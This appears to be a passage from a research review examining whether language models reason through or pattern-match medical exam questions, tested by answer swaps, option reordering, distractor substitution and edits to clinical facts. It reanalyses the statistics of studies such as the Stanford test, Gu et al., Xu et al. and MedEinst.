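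| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Altered accuracy (%) | Fall (points) | Fall relative to the original score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72 | 60 | 12 | 17 |
| o3-mini | 89 | 65 | 24 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 58 | 26 | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 | 46 | 53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 | 9 | 57 | 86 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the group, scored 9% on questions with four options, where random guessing would give 25%. A model that failed to recognize the answer would score about as well as guessing, so GPT-3.5 Turbo must have been avoiding "None of the other answers." Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models could have learned to do this from old exams, where such an option is common but seldom correct.

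This is good evidence that some models follow patterns, but the pattern comes from how people write exams, so a model could have learned it and still reason properly about symptoms.

The researchers also looked for memorization, since models may have seen public questions during training. Accuracy fell more on MMLU than on the private questions, as expected if the models had memorized public questions. But the two sets differ in subject and difficulty, which could also explain the gap. The researchers write that accuracy fell more in a test's original language than in translation, but their averages show the opposite. On MMLU, which was written in English, accuracy fell 56.9% in English and 58.4% in Spanish. On the private questions, which were written in Spanish, it fell 49.8% in Spanish and 50.2% in English.

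Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026) are more cautious in their later paper, *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*. They describe the differences between languages as minimal and suggest that task difficulty matters more than whether a model has seen the questions, though they still find partial effects of exposure. The Stanford test has no private questions for comparison, so it can't show how much of the fall in MedQA scores comes from memorized answers.

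### The radiation oncology physics exam

A Mayo Clinic team had already used the swap on a specialist exam in *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* (Wang, Holmes and colleagues, 2024). They started from 100 questions by an experienced medical physicist, 17 of which required a calculation. They shuffled the answer options five times to make new versions of the exam, in case a model had seen the published one. They tested GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, all in versions from before October 2024.

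All five models averaged over 80% on the shuffled exams. The researchers compared them with a group of nine people (four board-certified physicists, three residents and two research fellows), using the group's most common answer to each question, and o1-preview scored higher than the group. When "None of the above" replaced the correct option, every model's score fell steeply, though o1-preview and GPT-4o still scored higher than the others.

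Many of these questions suit the swap better than the "Reassurance" question does. One asks which particle an electric field can't accelerate, and the options are neutrons, protons, electrons and positrons. The last three all carry a charge, so when "None of the above" replaces neutrons, it is clearly right. That wording was slightly careless, because the researchers also shuffled the position of the new option, which sometimes put it first. The Stanford wording, "None of the other answers," avoids this problem.

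The calculation questions are the most informative, because a model that works out a number and doesn't find it on the list can choose "None of the above" without judging the other options. Gemini 1.5 Pro got only 24% of these right with a short prompt, but 68% with a prompt that told it to explain its reasoning first and solve the problem step by step. Its low score with the short prompt is therefore weak evidence that it couldn't do the calculations. The step-by-step prompt also helped Llama and Claude, but it changed the scores of o1-preview and GPT-4o by only about one point.

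### What people would score

The Stanford study did not test people on the altered questions. This is a serious gap, because the claim that a reasoner's score should stay the same applies to people too. If doctors' scores also fell by 15 points, a similar fall in a model's score would not be a sign of pattern matching.

Wang and colleagues had nine people's answers to the original physics exam but decided not to give them the altered version because people would soon notice that the answer was always "None of the above." The models got each question separately, so they couldn't notice this pattern. Mixing altered and ordinary questions would have solved the problem for people. Sánchez Salido and colleagues also leave the comparison with people to future work.

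*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) compares humans with language models on multiple-choice questions, and its subtitle claims "parallel patterns" between them. If the same is true of medical exams, the question format causes part of the fall in accuracy and would affect any test-taker. Measuring that part would require testing a few dozen doctors or medical students on the 68 questions.

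### Models from late 2025

In May 2026, Guo and colleagues published the closest thing to a repeat of the Stanford study on newer models. They tested 17 models on MedQA, Indian entrance exam questions, and difficult cases from the *JAMA* journals that ask what the doctor should do next. GPT-5.2, released several months after the Stanford study, had to answer the *JAMA* cases immediately, with three wrong options. It scored 78.5% on the originals and 50.7% when "None of the above" replaced the right answer.

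The researchers say GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" less often than any other model, but in their results its rate was the highest or close to the highest on all three sets of questions.

They also dispute that pattern matching fully explains such falls, and cite the Stanford study among the work they disagree with. In further versions, they replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" or "I need assistance." On the *JAMA* cases, GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" about 25% of the time and "I need assistance" about 20%, compared with about half for "None of the above." They conclude that models avoid answers that give up authority, and attribute this to training that rewards helpfulness.

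Their evidence does show that the wording of the last option matters, which a simple account based on memorized answers wouldn't predict. But the three options don't mean the same thing. "I don't know" poorly describes the position of a model that has ruled out every listed treatment, and a model that wrongly identifies one of the treatments as correct has no reason to ask for assistance.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on general and medical questions. Each model rewrote a question so that "none of the above" became correct and then answered its own version. Some models failed to choose "none of the above." This is weak evidence about medical reasoning, because a model may have rewritten the question badly and left a correct option in it, which would make "none of the above" wrong. The margins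 of error for individual models are also wide.

There seems to be no published rerun of the Stanford questions on the flagship models of 2026.

### Why the two reasoning models did better

In the Stanford test, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answered 63 of the original questions correctly, but DeepSeek-R1 answered 57 of the altered ones correctly and Claude only 40. A difference of 17 questions between models with the same original score is hard to attribute to chance. The altered questions therefore measure something that ordinary accuracy doesn't, and DeepSeek-R1 did better on it. Its result also shows that a large drop in score isn't inevitable for language models, so the article's general doubts about their reasoning apply less to reasoning models, even those from early 2025.

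The evidence for o3-mini is weaker. It answered 11 fewer questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 18 fewer, but their confidence intervals overlap. On MMLU, which has thousands of questions, o3-mini lost 24 points and GPT-4o lost 26, even though only o3-mini is a reasoning model. On the private questions in English, o3-mini lost 15 points and GPT-4o lost 16.

It isn't clear why DeepSeek-R1 did better. All six models wrote out their reasoning, so that alone can't explain the difference. Reasoning models usually write much more, which gives them room to check each option, and this helps on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 may therefore have checked the options more thoroughly without understanding the patients any better. It also differs from the other models in its size, training data and developer, and any of these could affect how readily it chooses "None of the other answers."

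Comparing one model with its reasoning mode on and off, as Hong and colleagues did with Qwen3-8B and distracting sentences, would remove most of these differences. For questions with a replaced answer, the step-by-step results from Guo and colleagues come closest to this comparison, but they are hard to interpret. On MedQA with three wrong options, writing out the reasoning raised the average score by 4.0 points on the altered questions and 0.7 points on the originals. But it lowered GPT-5.2's score on the originals by 11.5 points, which is surprising for a leading model and may reflect the prompt more than the reasoning.

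## Exam questions with reordered or substituted options

The Stanford team replaced the right answer, which changes what the model has to work out. A milder test keeps the right answer and either shuffles the options or replaces some of the wrong ones, so the patient and the correct diagnosis stay the same.

Studies of option order use different scores. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) defines average accuracy across orders, worst-case accuracy (the share of questions answered correctly in every order) and the flip rate (the share of order pairs that produce different answers). The average can stay the same while many individual answers change, as with rewritten patient messages.

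### Questions that need a picture

In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research selected 175 quiz questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed no one could answer without the accompanying image. One question reads only "What is the diagnosis?" and lists carcinoid syndrome, dermatomyositis, endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria as options. Without the photograph, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini all still picked dermatomyositis, the correct answer.

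The researchers asked every question with and without its image, then repeated both versions with the options in random order. Random guessing among five options would get about 35 of the 175 questions right. The table gives the number of right answers, calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | No image, original order | No image, reordered | Image, original order | Image, reordered |
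|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66 | 56 | 116 | 124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 58 | 118 | 123 |
| o3 | 66 | 55 | 108 | 112 |
| o4-mini | 59 | 59 | 103 | 97 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 1 | 81 | 82 |

When the options were reordered, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.71% to 32.00% without the image, or ten fewer correct answers, and rose from 66.28% to 70.85% with it. GPT-4o usually refused to answer without the image, so its scores in the first two columns are weak evidence about the effect of option order. Gu and colleagues write that every model lost accuracy without the image, but o4-mini's score didn't change.

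The pattern makes sense if order matters mainly when a model is guessing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model scores each option and adds 5 points to whichever is listed first. Without the photograph, dermatomyositis might score 30 and porphyria 28, so listing porphyria first would put it ahead, 33 to 30. With the photograph, dermatomyositis might score 85 and porphyria 6, and reordering the options could not change the answer.

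*Consider, Then Choose* (2026) found direct evidence for this mechanism in other models. It had language models pick an option letter without writing any reasoning, and also asked about each option separately to measure how the models ranked the options without the effect of order. Order mostly affected which of the few highest-ranked options a model picked, and it changed the answer more often when the model was uncertain.

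### Whether ten questions are enough

The standard error of a score, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.377 and *n* = 175, the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error on GPT-5's 37.71% is about 7 points either way. If the two runs had used different questions, the margin on the difference between them would be about 10 points, well above the observed fall of 5.7 points.

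The runs used the same questions, so McNemar's test, which the Stanford team also used, suits them better. If GPT-5 went from right to wrong on 15 questions and from wrong to right on 5, the test gives a *p*-value of 0.04. If those counts were 20 and 10, the *p*-value is 0.10. Gu and colleagues don't report these counts. They also don't report a repeat run in the original order, and a model that is guessing will change many answers even without reordering.

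They also treat changes of similar size differently. They say that random variation may explain the gains with the image, such as GPT-5's eight extra questions, but they take the ten questions lost without the image as a sign of shortcuts. Stronger evidence for a real effect is that three of the four models that usually answered without the image lost between 7 and 11 questions each. This evidence is still weaker than it seems, because the models answered the same 175 questions and probably saw the same new order.

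A general bias toward certain positions wouldn't explain the losses either. The right answers were spread almost evenly over the five positions, so favoring option B, for example, would help or hurt a model about as often in one order as in the other. In the four questions that the paper prints in full, the original options are in alphabetical order, which gives no clue to the diagnosis. A model could benefit from that order if it had memorized the published quiz during training. Otherwise the losses are probably due to chance.

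### Wrong options as clues

In the substitution test, the researchers replaced one to four of the wrong options with options from other questions in the same collection. For the dermatomyositis question, the new list might include a subdural hematoma and a swallowed object. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Image | None replaced | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No | 37.7 | 33.1 | 29.2 | 24.3 | 20.0 |
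| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 37.1 | 38.9 | 35.4 | 26.9 | 17.1 |
| o3 | No | 37.7 | 29.7 | 27.4 | 21.1 | 20.0 |
| o4-mini | No | 33.7 | 36.6 | 32.6 | 24.6 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 66.3 | 69.7 | 73.7 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 67.4 | 72.0 | 73.7 | 82.3 | 92.6 |
| o3 | Yes | 61.7 | 68.6 | 70.9 | 80.6 | 89.1 |
| o4-mini | Yes | 58.9 | 62.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 | 85.1 |

The rise in score with the image is unsurprising, because a photograph of a rash makes a subdural hematoma easy to rule out, and a doctor's score would rise too. The rise also shows how much a question's difficulty depends on its wrong options. GPT-5 could tell dermatomyositis from a swallowed object more reliably than from lichen planus, another skin disease.

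The fall in accuracy without the image is more revealing, because the researchers changed only the wrong options, and the question gave no information about the patient before or after the change. Since all four models then scored no better than chance, the original wrong options must have supplied clues to the right answer.

Wrong options can help a model find the right answer in two ways. Exam writers build them around the right answer, so it tends to have the most in common with the rest of the list. The set of options can also identify a published question. Hundreds of quizzes include the question "What is the diagnosis?", but perhaps only one offers a particular set of five diseases, and a model that had seen it could recall the answer. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but unpublished questions, like the private exam questions that Sánchez Salido and colleagues used,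 would help.

Gu and colleagues suggest a third explanation, that models may rely on how often each diagnosis comes up, but this fits less well. Most of the replacements were presumably wrong answers in the questions they came from too, so a model that could recognize a typical quiz answer should have kept some advantage over them, and none of the four models did.

The researchers also write that models can guess correctly from as little as one familiar wrong option. The evidence for this is weak, because the models scored between 21.1% and 26.9% with three of the four wrong options replaced, when chance is 20% and the standard error is about 3 points. The clues seem to come from several options together, because GPT-5 lost 4 to 5 points with each replacement.

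In another version, the researchers replaced one wrong option with the word "Unknown." Without the image, GPT-5's score rose from 37.7% to 42.9% and Gemini's from 37.1% to 45.7%, but o3's fell to 34.3%, although the paper describes the gain as consistent across all models. Ignoring "Unknown" leaves four options instead of five, which alone raises the chance of a lucky guess from 20% to 25%. Gu and colleagues consider "Unknown" the proper answer when the image is missing. However, they told the models to reply only with an option and gave credit only for the original diagnosis, so a model that chose "Unknown" was marked wrong.

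### Text questions in a different order

Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation*, found that the order of the options had almost no effect. Their questions came from six medical collections, including MedQA and questions from the same New England journal, and the models could answer them from the text.

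The researchers mainly wanted to make the questions harder. They used a knowledge graph, a database that links diseases, drugs and symptoms, to trace paths from the terms in a question to related concepts that weren't the answer. DeepSeek V3, a large open model from late 2024, then used those paths to write new wrong options. The study also included a shuffling check, so both kinds of change can be compared on the same questions. The table shows average accuracy in percent over the six collections.

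| Model | Original options, original order | Original options, shuffled | New wrong options, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.1 | 47.8 | 36.4 |

Shuffling the options changed the two models' average scores by 0.3 and 0.6 points, and the largest change in any version of the test was 0.8 points. Substituting options lowered their scores by 10 and 11 points. The scores of the four other models in the study, including Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, fell by 10 to 12 points.

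Some scores changed more than the average. Shuffling lowered Qwen's score on questions from *The Lancet* by 3.2 points when DeepSeek V3 had written the incorrect options without the graph. Yang and colleagues report accuracy but not the flip rate, so a model could have changed many answers in both directions with little effect on its score. Still, shuffling the options hardly affects how many text questions these models get right.

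Part of the 10-point fall after substitution may come from flawed questions. The researchers told DeepSeek V3 to write options that were clearly incorrect, but they don't report that a clinician checked them, so some of the new options may be defensible answers. The new options also made MedXpertQA, the hardest of the six collections, easier for all six models.

### A fall of 27 to 45 points

One recent result differs greatly from these. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether the reasoning a model writes drives its answers, but they also ran a small check on option order. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, 200 questions from each of three exam collections and randomly reordered each question's options once.

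| Questions | Original order (%) | Reordered (%) | Fall (points) | Same option chosen both times (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 76.5 | 32.0 | 44.5 | 28.5 |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 69.5 | 42.5 | 27.0 | 46.5 |
| Medical subjects in MMLU | 86.0 | 41.0 | 45.0 | 43.0 |

If these figures are right, GPT-4o-mini changed its answer on about 61% of the questions only because the options were reordered. Xu and colleagues interpret this as heavy reliance on position, and mention that the model may have seen the public questions in training. A model that had memorized "C" for a question would answer incorrectly when C became a different disease. But for memorization to explain the result, the model would have had to memorize the answer letters for a large share of the questions in three collections.

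The researchers don't state whether they updated the answer key when they reordered the options. If they kept the old letters as the key, a model that always chose the correct option would score about 25%, because that option keeps its original letter a quarter of the time. The reported scores are closer to 25% than to the original scores, but two of the three are well above 25%.

The last column suggests that the team did translate letters back into options, at least for that comparison. A mistake there could also produce a collapse. Applying the shuffle a second time instead of undoing it would return each option to its original place half the time, so a model that always chose the same option would seem to agree with itself on about 50% of questions. The reported rates for MedMCQA and MMLU are near that, but the rate for MedQA isn't. This doesn't show that anyone made the mistake.

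Wang and colleagues shuffled the physics exam five times, checked the new positions of the correct answers, and verified the extracted letters by hand. Xu and colleagues describe no such checks. They tested one model and call their test diagnostic rather than exhaustive. Until someone reruns it with a verified answer key, their result is better treated as an outlier than as evidence about medical models in general.

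### Which models failed in 2024

Reordering was already a common test before these medical studies. In *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) shuffled the MMLU answer options twice and tested ten open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They counted a question only if the model answered it correctly in both the original and the shuffled order, then averaged the scores from the two shuffles. This score cannot exceed the original accuracy, so a drop was almost certain for every model.

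The size of the fall is more informative. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses at random among the four options on the rest. Then

original accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) / 4

right in both orders = *k* + (1 − *k*) / 16

The last column of the table uses the first equation to find *k* and the second to predict the stricter score.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Right in both orders (%) | Predicted from guessing (%) |
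|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B Instruct | 80.3 | 75.3 | 75.4 |
| Llama-2-70B | 69.0 | 58.8 | 61.3 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 66.4 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| Falcon-40B Instruct | 54.7 | 39.8 | 43.4 |
| Gemma-7B Instruct | 51.7 | 38.0 | 39.6 |

The models' scores fell about as much as if reordering the options made them guess again at random on every question they didn't know and left their other answers unchanged. This prediction is within 4 points for all ten models. Weaker models lost more mostly because they guessed on more questions. Losses were larger on problem-solving subjects such as mathematics, where shuffling also puts numerical options out of their usual order.

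*MedBench* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a Chinese medical benchmark, used a stricter rule, rotating the options and giving a point only if the model was right in every rotation.

| Model | One order | Every rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.2 | 63.8 |
| PULSE (medical) | 48.8 | 20.2 |
| ChatGLM3 | 29.8 | 0 |
| BenTsao (medical) | 20.6 | 0 |
| BianQue2 (medical) | 3.1 | 0 |

The zeros are less dramatic than they look, because a model that always picked the same letter would score 20% to 25% in one order, depending on the number of options, and zero under the rotation rule. A model that guessed would score about the same. ChatGLM3 and BenTsao had little medical knowledge to begin with, and BianQue2 scored so far below chance that it probably often failed to name an option. PULSE is more troubling because it was right about half the time in one order but kept fewer than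 half of those points under the rotation rule. The failures in 2024 were therefore mostly among small or early models, including specialized medical ones, while GPT-3.5 kept nearly all its answers.

### What newer models do

The most reassuring results on newer models come from law. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested eight models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with the answer options shuffled. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, scored within 2 points of their original accuracy. The leading models' answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions, and the small models' on 25% to 30%. The two kinds of change were about equally common, so the small models' average scores looked steady even though many of their answers changed.

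High accuracy may also hide a remaining bias. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), Tamba tested four commercial models with the answer options in every possible order and detected a preference for certain positions only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, a model gets nearly everything right whatever its preferences. Better scores on easy exams are therefore weak evidence that the preference is gone.

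*Seeing Is Locating* (2026) tests models on images outside medicine. GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 model, still scored 1.1 to 1.5 points higher with the options in their original order than with them shuffled. The researchers suggest that the model may have seen the original order before, or that this order happened to suit its strong preference for certain positions. For medical questions, the newest models with published results on reordering seem to be GPT-5 and the others in the Microsoft study.

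Accuracy is also an unreliable measure of stability when developers try to fix the problem. In *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), changing how multiple-choice questions were asked sometimes made answers more stable but no more accurate. In one case, accuracy improved while the model's preference for certain answer positions grew stronger.

### Why reordering is the weaker test

Reordering the options matters when a model has no strong reason to prefer one, because it wasn't given the image the question refers to, lacks the medical knowledge, or finds two answers almost equally good. It matters more with longer lists, which are more likely to contain options that seem almost equally good. A model that knows the answer will usually choose it wherever it appears.

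A model can also pass the reordering test by using clues in the options, which reordering leaves in place. When Gu and colleagues withheld the images, GPT-5 got 31 more questions right than expected by chance with the options in their original order, and 21 more than chance after they were shuffled. Substituting all four wrong options eliminated this advantage. Shuffling alone would have missed most of what the models were using.

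Substituting new wrong options can make a question easier, harder or ambiguous, so researchers have to work out how much of any change in score comes from the model and how much from the new options. Reordering the options leaves the question the same, so any change in score beyond sampling noise is a fault in the model.

Option order could matter in hospital software that makes a model choose from a fixed list, such as urgency levels, particularly for borderline patients, but not when someone simply describes a swollen calf to a chatbot. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, a paper on interpreting seizure symptoms, describes a precaution from an earlier medical system, Medprompt, which runs each question several times with the options in different orders and takes the most common answer. This stops a bias toward one position from deciding the answer, but it doesn't remove the clues in the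 wrong options.

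## Whether the models follow the clinical content

The experiments on typos, tone and option order measure *stability*, meaning whether advice stays the same when an irrelevant feature of the message changes. Good advice should also be *responsive*, meaning that it changes when an important fact changes. A chatbot that told everyone to see a doctor would be perfectly stable but not responsive, because it would give the same advice to the patient with the newly swollen calf and to someone whose ankles swell a little every summer.

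*PSF-Med* (2026) counts how often a medical image model's answer flips when researchers reword the question, and how often it stays the same when they remove the image. A model that gives the same answer without the image probably wasn't using it.

### Editing the medical facts

Xu and colleagues, who also tested option order, spent most of their audit on responsiveness. They gave 14 models 200 questions from each of four collections (MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medical subjects in MMLU) and asked for step-by-step reasoning. A program then edited the questions by changing the patient's age or sex, replacing a severity word with its opposite (such as "mild" with "severe"), or negating a finding (such as changing "reports" a fever to "does not report" one).

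In the paper's main example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose acetazolamide as the drug that prevents acute mountain sickness. The program then changed "acute" to "chronic," but the model still reasoned about the acute illness and gave the same answer.

Chronic mountain sickness is a different disease, in which people who spend a long time at high altitude make too many red blood cells, thickening their blood, according to *The efficacy and safety of acetazolamide in chronic mountain sickness*. But acetazolamide is also one of the most effective drugs for the chronic form, according to *Altitude hypoxia and hypoxemia*. That evidence is about treatment and the question is about prevention, but none of the other options (dexamethasone, digoxin and diltiazem) is obviously better. The model's answer was therefore defensible, although it reasoned about the wrong disease.

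The audit's main measure is the share of edits that neither appear in the written reasoning nor change the answer. The table covers 10,615 edits to age, sex, severity or negation.

| | Answer unchanged (%) | Answer changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the edit | 7.6 | 2.9 |
| Reasoning doesn't mention the edit | 72.9 | 16.6 |

The 72.9% figure applies to 11 open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The other three models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose reasoning the researchers didn't store.

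A model can use a detail without writing it down, just as a doctor explaining a diagnosis doesn't always repeat the patient's age. Judging by the rates at which the program could make each kind of edit, more than half of the edits changed the patient's age or sex. The paper also doesn't report how often the models' reasoning mentioned the original detail before the edit. If a model mentioned the age in 10% of its explanations both before and after, the low figure would show only that it rarely mentions ages. The mountain-sickness case is stronger evidence because the reasoning repeats the old word, but the measure doesn't separate such contradictions from omissions.

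When a second model judged whether the reasoning used the edit in any wording, the share was 74.3%, so word matching doesn't explain the high figure.

### Whether the answers should have changed

Two board-certified clinicians examined 197 of the edited questions, and Xu and colleagues report that the original answer remained defensible after 98.5% of the edits. If so, a model was usually right to keep that answer.

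The 98.5% includes questions on which a clinician called the effect of the edit ambiguous. Both clinicians said the answer had not shifted for only 60.4% of the questions. In about 50 of the 197 questions, the only edit was an added irrelevant sentence, which shouldn't change any answer. Without those questions, the 60.4% could be as low as 47%. Still, the clinicians never agreed that an edit had clearly changed the answer. The audit therefore contains hardly any cases in which a model that follows the clinical content should have changed its answer.

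This also limits what the paper's combined score for sensitivity can show. If *a* is the share of answers that change after a harmless edit, and *b* the share that change after a medical one, the score is

*b* / 2 + (1 − *a*) / 2

The score equals 0.5 whenever *a* and *b* are the same, and the models averaged between 0.50 and 0.54, which the paper describes as chance-like. But when the right answer almost never changes, a perfect model would have *a* and *b* both near zero and would also score about 0.5. Xu and colleagues recognize that a changed answer is not clear evidence of careful reading, so they rely on the written reasoning instead.

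The rates for particular edits are more informative. The table gives the simple average and range of each rate across nine open models, based on the paper's results.

| Edit to the question | Answers that changed (%) | Range across models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence removed | 44 | 33–72 |
| One irrelevant sentence added | 29 | 17–72 |
| Finding negated | 21 | 3–58 |
| Age or sex changed | 17 | 3–63 |
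| Severity word reversed | 15 | 4–56 |

In all nine models, adding an irrelevant sentence changed more answers than reversing a severity word did. This is weak evidence that the models respond more to irrelevant details than to clinical ones, because the program could add a sentence to nearly every question, but only 14% contained a severity word to reverse. One of the five supposedly irrelevant sentences also says that the patient had a dental cleaning last month, which exam writers often use as a clue to an infected heart valve.

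In eight of the nine models, removing a sentence changed more answers than adding one did, and in the ninth the two changed equally many. These models' answers depend on the content of the question, though not only on that.

Xu and colleagues also altered the model's written reasoning, for example by deleting a step or changing a number, and let the model continue. The median change in accuracy was about zero. Asking for reasoning also did no better than asking for the answer directly, and the researchers conclude that the visible reasoning is largely decorative. Even if it is, the model could still use the patient's facts without writing them down. The model also still had the full question, so it could work out the answer again after the change.

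### Questions whose familiar answer is wrong

Keeping an old answer is clearly a mistake only when the facts have made it wrong. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents mARC-QA, a set of 100 exam-style questions in which the usual answer doesn't fit. The questions are meant to test for what psychologists call the *Einstellung* effect, getting stuck on a familiar solution.

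In one question, a patient with no brain takes a blood thinner. Blood thinners often lead to brain bleeds in exam questions, but this patient can't have one, so the right response is to ask for more history. GPT-4o still answered that a bleed was possible. In another question, about a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 proposed a special forehead cuff that does not exist.

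Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models, DeepSeek-R1 (52%), DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro (50% each) and o1 (48%), all scored significantly lower. These models date from around the end of 2024, so current ones may score differently.

The questions target habits that the researchers expected models to have, so the 14-point gap between the physicians and the best model is not a fair estimate of their relative skill in a clinic. Kim and colleagues write that such questions are unlikely to come up in practice. They also acknowledge that physician review of the medical content doesn't establish that the questions measure fixation rather than some other weakness.

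On 20 of the questions, most of the physicians were wrong too. Physicians' accuracy was 36% on those 20 and 73% on the rest, partly because the 20 were selected for physicians' errors. DeepSeek-R1 got 51% on the same 20, which implies about 52% on the other 80. Those 20 questions were therefore no harder for the model than the others, so it doesn't simply make the physicians' mistakes more often.

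*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a larger and newer test, changes the facts within a case. It uses 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The second case in each pair keeps most of the first but replaces the findings that distinguish the correct diagnosis from the closest alternative, so that the alternative becomes correct. The table gives the results per 100 pairs, calculated from the published rates.

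| Model (all from 2025) | First case right | Switched to the new correct diagnosis | Kept the old diagnosis | Chose something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54 | 16 | 28 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 | 11 | 33 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42 | 12 | 18 | 12 |

When GPT-5 had diagnosed the first case correctly, it wrongly kept that diagnosis for the second case 52% of the time and switched to the correct one 29% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to fixation on statistically likely diagnoses. These results are the best evidence so far that strong models can miss a decisive change in the facts.

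It may reflect confusion more than fixation, though. The researchers chose cases whose two leading diagnoses were almost equally probable in the source data. A model that couldn't tell them apart and picked at random would also keep its first diagnosis about half the time. A fixed preference should produce a rate well above half, and Gemini's rate (61%) fits that pattern better than GPT-5's.

Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs, and 96.1% met the researchers' standards. The physicians didn't take the test themselves, so it isn't known how often a doctor would miss the same changes. The second case in each pair keeps most of the details that fitted the first diagnosis, which could mislead people too.

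### Four explanations for sensitivity to wording

A model that changes its advice when a patient adds "maybe" could be doing so for several reasons.

Some of the change may be sampling noise that remains after researchers subtract the results of a repeat run, since a small study can't remove noise exactly. Any rewording may also change the model's answer in cases where it was already unsure. In a test of chest X-ray models, *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) measured uncertainty by the spread of a model's probabilities across the possible answers. In pairs of questions where rewording changed one answer but not the other, uncertainty was higher about 82% of the time for the question whose answer changed.

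*Shortcut learning* means reaching right answers through cues that correlate with them in the data, rather than through the facts that make them right. A model might associate a flight and a swollen calf with a clot without taking into account that the calf has looked the same for years. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025), a test of clinical inference, calls models' failures "systematic, not stochastic" and attributes them to shallow heuristics tied to the surface form of the text. Models also score lower on exam questions when the right answer is removed, which fits this explanation, although those questions are also harder.

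The training text may also link writing style to care. If people who wrote dramatically on health forums more often got reassurance in reply, a model could learn to reassure dramatic writers. This would also be a shortcut, one that reproduces how people have treated one another.

Finally, the model may give the wrong weight to real evidence, such as a patient's hedging. *Sense and Sensitivity* limits how much this can explain, because GPT-4o still lost some accuracy on cases where most physicians held steady. The paper's examples also include models moving toward more care and toward less. MedDistractQA is a clearer case of wrong weighting, because its added sentences contained no evidence about the patient.

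The explanations predict different results when researchers repeat a message, have several independent writers add the same tone to it, and change a decisive fact.

| Explanation | Same message again | Same tone from independent writers | Decisive fact changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Advice varies as much as after a rewrite | No consistent direction | Advice follows the fact |
| Shortcut learning | Advice mostly steady | Depends on how closely the wording matches familiar cases | Familiar answer persists |
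| Link between style and care | Advice mostly steady | Same direction for many illnesses | Advice follows the fact |
| Poorly weighted evidence | Advice mostly steady | Same direction as doctors, but too far | Advice follows the fact |

Doctors have to read the same messages so that researchers can tell whether a model has learned a link between writing style and care or is weighing real evidence poorly. If an anxious tone slightly raises or lowers both doctors' and models' estimates of the risk, the model is giving a real clue the wrong weight. If the tone changes only the models' estimates, and in the same direction for a rash as for chest pain, a learned link is more likely. Both groups should estimate the probability of a serious illness, because yes/no answers are too coarse to show these changes.

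Several explanations could be true at once, and MedEinst and the tone experiments may measure different faults. A model could miss a changed finding because it doesn't know which finding distinguishes two diseases, and tone could separately affect its triage.

### An experiment with all the controls

No medical study seems to have combined these controls, but a study of consumer complaints comes close. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two language models rewrite complaints to American financial regulators in 36 writing styles, which varied by the writer's age, region, education and social class. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and a model called Jev, which gives a probability for each option, then decided whether the customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing. Priest also rescored identical texts, changed the order of the options, and edited the facts, for example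 by adding a documented bank error.

Changing the facts affected the three systems 49 to 387 times as much as changing the writing style. Complaints written in the style of older, college-educated or higher-status people got slightly more generous treatment, but the gap in how often people received money was at most 0.5 percentage points. Even so, two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time.

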